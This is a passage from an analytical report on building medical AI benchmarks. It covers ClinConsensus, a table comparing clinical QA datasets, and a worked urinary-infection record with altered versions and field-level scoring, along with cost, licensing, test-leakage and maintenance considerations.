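*ClinConsensus* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests more specific criteria. This benchmark, from the Chinese company Alibaba, has 2,500 cases in Chinese, each with exactly 30 criteria, compared with a median of 11 per conversation in HealthBench. In a pilot, most cases needed 28 to 32 criteria to cover the important content, and a fixed number makes scores easier to compare. About 42% of the criteria appear in only one case.

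The criteria combine expert judgement with guidelines. Physicians wrote them using a list of 73 general principles. One principle ranks guidelines by region, with Chinese ones first and East Asian ones next. But Zheng and colleagues show the link between criteria and guidelines for only one example case.

Two groups of physicians, 135 people in all, independently made the same 82,500 judgements about models' replies. Zheng and colleagues measured agreement with macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for "met" and "not met". Agreement averaged 0.77, compared with 0.57 to 0.73 for physicians across HealthBench's themes.

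Both groups marked about half of the criteria as met, so a macro-F1 of 0.77 means they agreed on roughly 77% of the judgements, much the same as in HealthBench. But chance agreement is less likely when the labels are evenly divided, so kappa is about 0.54, compared with just under 0.4 for HealthBench. Specific criteria may have contributed to the higher kappa, but the replies and the physicians also differed.

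Whether physicians agree can depend as much on the wording of a reply as on the wording of the criteria. In one case, a patient with diabetes had chest tightness, breathlessness and very high blood pressure. The two groups largely agreed about Grok 4.1 Fast's reply (macro-F1 of 0.92) but not about Claude Opus 4.6's (0.25). Claude's advice was sensible but general, and the physicians differed over whether it met criteria that called for specifics, such as when to seek emergency care. Stating in the criteria whether general advice counts could prevent some of these disputes.

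Thirty criteria also ask for more than most doctors write. When physicians answered 285 of the cases themselves, other physicians judged that they had met an average of 10.2 criteria. Zheng and colleagues used this average to set a threshold:

score = max(0, criteria met − 9) / 21

A reply that meets nine of the 30 criteria scores 0, one that meets 15 scores 0.29, and one that meets all 30 scores 1. The median physician met nine, so at least half of the physicians' answers would score 0. GPT-5.2, the best model tested, met 52.1% of the criteria and scored 0.33. These results don't show that it gives better answers than physicians, because the physicians' answers had different graders and may have been shorter.

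Zheng and colleagues count every criterion equally, so a reply loses as much for omitting a disclaimer as for failing to send a patient to hospital. They leave weighting and penalties for unsafe advice to future work. HealthBench gives its criteria weights from −10 to +10, so a dangerous mistake can be penalised more heavily.

Physicians spent 8 to 16 hours writing each case and another 2 to 4 reviewing it. Zheng and colleagues put the total cost at about 1.6 million yuan. Across 2,500 cases, that comes to only 40 to 46 yuan (about $6) per hour, so a similar dataset would probably cost much more in a country where physicians earn more.

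## What a complete record would contain and what it would cost

ClinConsensus took many hours of physicians' work, yet readers cannot trace most of its criteria to a guideline. Other datasets record their sources well but do not describe the patient or the place. In the table below, "yes" means a dataset records the field for most of its questions, and "partly" means it does so for some questions or in a weaker form. "Conflict" means disagreement between sources that apply to the same patient.

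| Dataset | Rationale | Source ranking | Locality | Patient context | Conflict | Unanswerable questions | Who checked the labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BioASQ | Yes | No | No | No | No | Partly | Biomedical experts |
| PubMedQA | Yes | No | No | No | No | Partly | Two medical students |
| RealMedQA | Partly | No | No | No | No | No | Medical students |
| DeepSeek-R1's exam explanations | Yes | No | No | Partly | No | No | Physicians and trainees |
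| MedEvidence | Partly | Yes | No | No | Partly | Yes | Three annotators with graduate education |
| MEB | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | No | Partly | Clinicians |
| CPGBench | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | No | No | Clinicians, on a sample |
| Google and BMJ's regional pairs | Partly | No | Yes | Yes | No | No | A language model |
| emrQA | Yes | No | No | Yes | No | No | Nobody; a program reused experts' labels |
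| DiSCQ | No | No | No | Yes | No | No | No answers to check |
| ArchEHR-QA | Yes | No | No | Yes | No | No | Clinicians |
| CliniCARE-Bench | Partly | No | No | Yes | No | Yes | Three models; clinicians on a sample |
| MetaMedQA | No | No | No | Partly | No | Yes | Its builders |
| HealthBench | No | No | Partly | Yes | No | Partly | Physicians |

Eleven of the 14 datasets have some form of rationale, and ten have some patient context. Only four record anything about place, three rank their sources or rate the evidence, and one records conflict. Half have some way to test abstention, though it is often weak. MEB, for example, penalises an answer that treats an untested value as a real result, but it has no questions on which the system should abstain.

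Some fields never appear in the same dataset. MedEvidence, the only dataset that records conflict, has no fields for patients or places. No dataset gives both a certainty rating and a second answer for another region. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) similarly finds that no single rubric or benchmark covers all of clinical reasoning. Running a system on several datasets doesn't solve this, because a system that reports a conflict between two trials may still miss a conflict that matters only to patients with weak kidneys.

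Two datasets may store the same information differently. MEB records evidence certainty and recommendation strength separately, but Tan and colleagues had GPT-4o put both into one text field for CPGBench. A tester looking for strong recommendations based on weak evidence would have to separate them.

### A record for one urinary infection

In 2021, Kell and colleagues asked, "Which antibiotic should I use for urinary tract infections?" The NICE guideline on lower urinary tract (bladder) infection still recommends the drug and dose they quoted. NICE last reviewed the guideline in April 2019 and will review it again only if new evidence is likely to change the advice.

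The question as worded has no single correct drug, because NICE has separate tables for men, children, pregnant women and other women, and the choice also depends on eGFR, an estimate of how fast the kidneys filter blood. The record therefore has to describe a patient, and the one used here is invented. The local advice comes from the Nottinghamshire Area Prescribing Committee's *Lower UTI/Cystitis* (2022).

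| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Question | Which antibiotic should I use for this woman's urinary tract infection? |
| Patient | Aged 67, lives at home. Two days of burning and frequent urination, no fever or flank pain. eGFR 68 last week. No diabetes, catheter, allergies or earlier urinary infections. No antibiotics in the past year |
| Place | A general practice in Nottingham |
| Date | December 2026 |
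| Reference answer | Nitrofurantoin, 100 mg modified-release twice a day for 3 days, to take now or keep as a back-up. Send a urine sample first |
| Source passage | NICE: "Nitrofurantoin (if estimated glomerular filtration rate [eGFR] is 45 ml/minute or more)" |
| Source rank | National guideline first for whether to treat; local guideline first for which drug |
| Evidence certainty | Not stated with the recommendation |
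| Conflicting sources | NICE also accepts trimethoprim if the risk of resistance is low; the Nottinghamshire guideline rules it out at her age |
| What would change the answer | eGFR below 45, fever or flank pain, a culture showing resistance |
| Next review | NICE: no fixed date. Nottinghamshire: due May 2025 |

The short answer from 2021, "trimethoprim 200mg", is defensible under the national guideline from NICE but wrong under the local one from Nottinghamshire. Ranking by document type would favour NICE, which would get an A under MEB's tiers, while the Nottinghamshire document would probably get no more than a C. But NICE tells prescribers to take account of local resistance data, and the Nottinghamshire Area Prescribing Committee restricted trimethoprim because resistance had risen locally. A dataset builder should therefore rank the sources separately for each part of the answer.

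The certainty field is harder to fill because NICE's wording gives only a hint. NICE says to "offer" men and pregnant women an immediate prescription, but to "consider" an immediate or back-up one for other women. The weaker verb suggests some doubt about whether the 67-year-old needs an antibiotic at all. It doesn't show how good the evidence is for nitrofurantoin over another drug. The builder would have to check NICE's separate evidence review for that, and entering "not stated" would be better than guessing.

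The local guideline was due for review in May 2025, so the builder should also ask the committee whether its advice still stands.

### Changing one fact at a time

| Version | Reference answer | Deciding fact |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Nitrofurantoin | eGFR is above 45 |
| eGFR is 38 | Pivmecillinam or fosfomycin | Weak kidneys make nitrofurantoin a last resort, and her age rules out trimethoprim in Nottinghamshire |
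| eGFR is 38, and she lives in an English town with low resistance and no local age limit | Trimethoprim | Local resistance |
| The clinician doesn't give her eGFR | Ask for it, or give an answer for each side of the threshold | Kidney function is missing |
| The clinician doesn't mention fever or flank pain | Ask before naming a drug | Site of infection is unclear |
| She has fever and flank pain | Not nitrofurantoin, pivmecillinam or fosfomycin; follow the guideline on kidney infection | The infection has probably spread |

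The case for abstaining is clearest in the version that omits fever and flank pain. According to the Nottinghamshire Area Prescribing Committee's *Antimicrobial Bulletin* (2022), hospitals were seeing more patients who had been given these three drugs for kidney infections or fever, which put them at risk of sepsis. A system that names one of the drugs without asking about those symptoms could contribute to the same mistake.

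A system doesn't have to abstain when only the eGFR is missing. It could even get around the missing value by recommending pivmecillinam, which needs no dose adjustment for poor kidney function, according to NHS Scotland's *Urinary tract infection (UTI)* (2026). That answer skips the first-choice drug without a reason, so the dataset's builder has to decide beforehand whether to give it any credit.

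A physician needs to approve the version set in another town, because NICE suggests that resistance is less likely in younger people and more likely in older people in residential care, and a 67-year-old who lives at home fits neither group. Dataset builders should avoid making the patient exactly 65, because the high-risk group in the Nottinghamshire text is patients over 65, while the group in its drug table includes those who are 65.

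Lowering the eGFR also reveals another conflict. NHS Highland's *Acute lower urinary tract infection in adults (no fever or flank pain)* advises caution with nitrofurantoin below an eGFR of 30, whereas NICE, Nottinghamshire and NHS Scotland use 45, so the sources disagree about a patient at 38 but not about one at 68. The conflict field should therefore state which patients the conflict affects. Otherwise, a system could earn credit for reporting a disagreement that doesn't apply to the patient.

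Where a patient lives can affect which antibiotics she can get, as well as how common resistance is. NHS Scotland lists cefalexin among its second choices for women who aren't pregnant, but NICE doesn't. In New Zealand, public funding for fosfomycin requires special approval and covers only some patients, according to bpac NZ (2025), which publishes advice for prescribers. An otherwise correct answer could leave a patient there with a prescription she can't afford.

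### A score for each field

These versions allow a tester to score each field separately. The percentages below are invented.

| Field | What earns the mark | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer | Right drug, dose and length of treatment | 96% | 84% |
| Rationale | The cited passage supports the answer | 94% | 72% |
| Source ranking | Uses the local guideline to choose between drugs | 92% | 70% |
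| Evidence certainty | Claims no more certainty than the source | 88% | 66% |
| Patient context | Right at both eGFR 68 and eGFR 38 | 90% | 78% |
| Locality | Right in both places | 80% | 72% |
| Conflict | Reports a disagreement only when it affects this patient | 40% | 70% |
| Unanswerable questions | Asks about fever when it is missing, and answers when it isn't | 10% | 78% |

Both systems average 74%. System A is better on complete questions, but it handles a missing fact properly only one time in ten. A clinic might still use it safely behind a form that requires the clinician to enter the patient's temperature, symptoms and kidney function, but the average doesn't show that the form is necessary.

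Zhao and colleagues warn that a single total can hide differences that matter for a particular use, and this happens on real benchmarks too. Baichuan-M4 came first overall on MEB, scoring 0.563 against 0.449 for OpenEvidence, but in the laboratory cases it earned only 8% of the points for recommending next steps, the lowest share of the ten models. Across all the questions, the models averaged 0.976 for avoiding the listed safety errors and 0.236 for evidence-based decisions.

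CPGBench's average ranks GPT-4o (44.1%) above Baichuan-M2-32B (41.8%), although Baichuan did better on the benchmark's most practical test, following the guidelines. GPT-4o's average was higher because it scored better at detecting recommendations and naming guidelines.

Testers should also separate out the questions on which a mistake could do serious harm. Tan and colleagues used a model to pick out 6,632 recommendations that could lead to severe harm within hours or days if a doctor missed them. All eight models followed these slightly less often than the full set of recommendations. Ruhrberg Estévez, Kather and colleagues (2026) argue in *How to benchmark medical AI agents* that tests should cover a system's reasoning, the safety of its process and its use of resources as well as its final output.

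### The price of a thousand items

A thousand ideal pairs would take about 7,700 model-written pairs or 4,500 student-written ones at the yields Kell and colleagues found for RealMedQA. The table extends their costs to physicians and second checkers. It also adds a newer model at the 75% yield that Cahoon and colleagues achieved on questions about patient records. The last row uses the 20 minutes per question that Polzak and colleagues report for MedEvidence.

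| A thousand items | Amount of work | One person | Two people |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo writes, students check | 7,692 pairs | $9,300 | $18,600 |
| Students write, students check | 4,494 pairs | $16,900 | $22,300 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo writes, physicians check | 7,692 pairs | $93,100 | $186,200 |
| Students write, physicians check | 4,494 pairs | $65,800 | $120,200 |
| Newer model writes, physicians check | 1,333 pairs | $16,100 | $32,300 |
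| Physicians write MedEvidence-style questions | 333 hours each | $50,000 | $100,000 |

The physician figures rest on these assumptions:

- a physician costs $150 an hour and a student $15;
- RealMedQA's $1.21 per check therefore buys just under five minutes of a student's time;
- a physician takes equally long, so each check costs $12.10;
- the second checker looks at every pair and accepts everything that the first accepted;
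- for MedEvidence-style questions, the second physician repeats all the work.

The assumption about the second checker is generous, given how poorly RealMedQA's checkers agreed.

GPT-3.5 Turbo's pairs cost less than the students' own when students check them, but more when physicians do, because the physicians spend most of their time rejecting bad questions. It would be cheaper for students to screen the model's pairs first. Two physicians could then check the thousand or so that remain, for a total of about $33,500. If the physicians rejected three in ten of those, the total would rise to about $47,900. The students might also throw out good questions that physicians would have kept.

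None of these items is a complete record like the one for the urinary infection. The times below are guesses based on a language model drafting the text.

| Task | Physician minutes per record |
|---|---|
| Write the patient, place and question | 15 |
| Find, copy and rank the sources | 20 |
| Look up the certainty of the evidence | 10 |
| Search for conflicting sources | 15 |
| Write five altered versions and their answers | 30 |
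| Second physician checks everything | 45 |
| Settle disagreements, both physicians' time | 15 |
| Total | 150 |

At $150 an hour, each record costs $375, so a thousand records cost $375,000. Each record contains six versions of one case, which gives 6,000 questions at $62.50 each. But a tester learns less from six versions of one case than from six unrelated cases, so the margin of error on an overall score would be closer to that of a thousand questions.

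The estimate could easily be too low. If each record took 10 to 20 hours, as each case did in ClinConsensus, a thousand records would cost $1.5 million to $3 million. The ClinConsensus physicians wrote far more criteria than this record needs, but they didn't have to trace conflicting guidelines or write local variants.

Updating the records would add a yearly cost. If a physician spent ten minutes a year checking each record's sources and 75 minutes on each record that needed revision, the cost would be about $44,000 a year with one record in ten needing revision. That one-in-ten rate is double the 5% a year found for Spanish guidelines, because each record depends on at least two sources. The cost would be $100,000 a year if four in ten needed revision, which is the share of BMJ's US monographs that had an important change over nine months.

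### Permission to use the sources

The estimates exclude licence fees. RealMedQA's recommendations came from NICE's data feed, which is free to use within the UK. The NICE (2023) guide lists a charge of £40,000 a year for use overseas, or £160,000 over a full four-year licence, with a free three-month trial. At $1.30 to the pound, the yearly charge is $52,000, more than the lower estimate for updating all thousand records.

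Builders in the UK can't simply rely on NICE's open licence either, because it excludes artificial intelligence uses, which require written permission and a signed agreement. A benchmark for AI systems would probably count as such a use, so a builder should ask NICE before starting.

The open licence also forbids changes to the wording of individual recommendations. A rationale field should hold the original text anyway, but the builder has to keep the reference answer separate and label it as the builder's own. The licence doesn't cover the British National Formulary (BNF), the UK's standard reference on medicines, and NICE can't license it on the publisher's behalf. NICE's footnote on nitrofurantoin and poor kidney function cites the BNF, so even one small record can involve a second copyright owner.

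Under the terms of its data feed, NICE normally expects users to refresh most stored content at least once a week. A test set has to stay fixed long enough for testers to compare systems, so its builder would need NICE's agreement to keep dated copies.

The problem grows with the number of countries. Restrictions on redistribution kept Tan and colleagues from releasing CPGBench's data, and anyone who rebuilds it from their list of websites may download different versions of the guidelines.

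Journals also limit what a dataset can include. MedEvidence contains full articles whose licences allow redistribution, and abstracts where Polzak and colleagues couldn't get an open copy.

### When test questions leak

Once a dataset is public, its questions and answers can end up in the text used to train later models. RealMedQA and MedEvidence are both free to download, so a later model could score well on them from memory, and no one could tell from the score alone.

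To test whether a system has learned new advice, a dataset builder has to choose recommendations that changed, because new guidelines can repeat old advice. Tan and colleagues examined 20 cases in which GPT-4o followed a recommendation published after its release. Some of those recommendations repeated older ones. For example, American guidance recommended yearly flu vaccination for everyone aged six months or over in both 2022 and 2024.

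The altered versions of a record offer some protection against memorisation. A system that has memorised "nitrofurantoin" for the 67-year-old will get the version with an eGFR of 38 wrong. A model can memorise every version the builder publishes, but a program can generate new ones by changing the eGFR, age and town within limits that a physician has approved.

Keeping questions private is the stronger protection, but it makes errors harder for outsiders to find. For MEB, Zhao and colleagues offer a public website with a leaderboard and a description of the benchmark, but a doctor who doubts a score needs to see the criterion and its source. Private questions also reach a model's developer the first time somebody tests the model through the developer's service, and the developer can keep them unless a contract forbids it.

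A builder could publish half the records in full and keep the other half private. A system that does much better on the public half has probably been exposed to it before. With 500 unrelated questions in each half and scores around 80%, a gap of up to five points could be chance, so this check would detect only substantial leakage.

### Who pays for updates

A research grant can pay for building a dataset, but the answers continue to go out of date after the grant ends. BioASQ keeps going by adding new questions for each year's competition, but revising old answers is separate work that produces fewer papers.

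Official bodies are also slow to revise their guidance. In 2022, the UK Health Security Agency began a partial review of its quick guide to diagnosing urinary infections. It consulted the public in May 2024 and approved the changes that December, according to UKHSA's *Diagnosis of urinary tract infections* (2025). A dataset that waited for official revisions could keep an outdated answer for two years after experts started to question it.

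The companies that sell clinical tools have the money to fund good tests and a reason to want them. But they also have a reason to prefer tests their own products do well on, and a company that maintained a benchmark would see the benchmark's private questions. Several companies could instead pay a university or public body to keep the records, with no say over the questions. At $100,000 a year for updates and $52,000 for the NICE licence, ten companies would pay about $15,000 each. Fees charged by any other guideline publishers would add to that.
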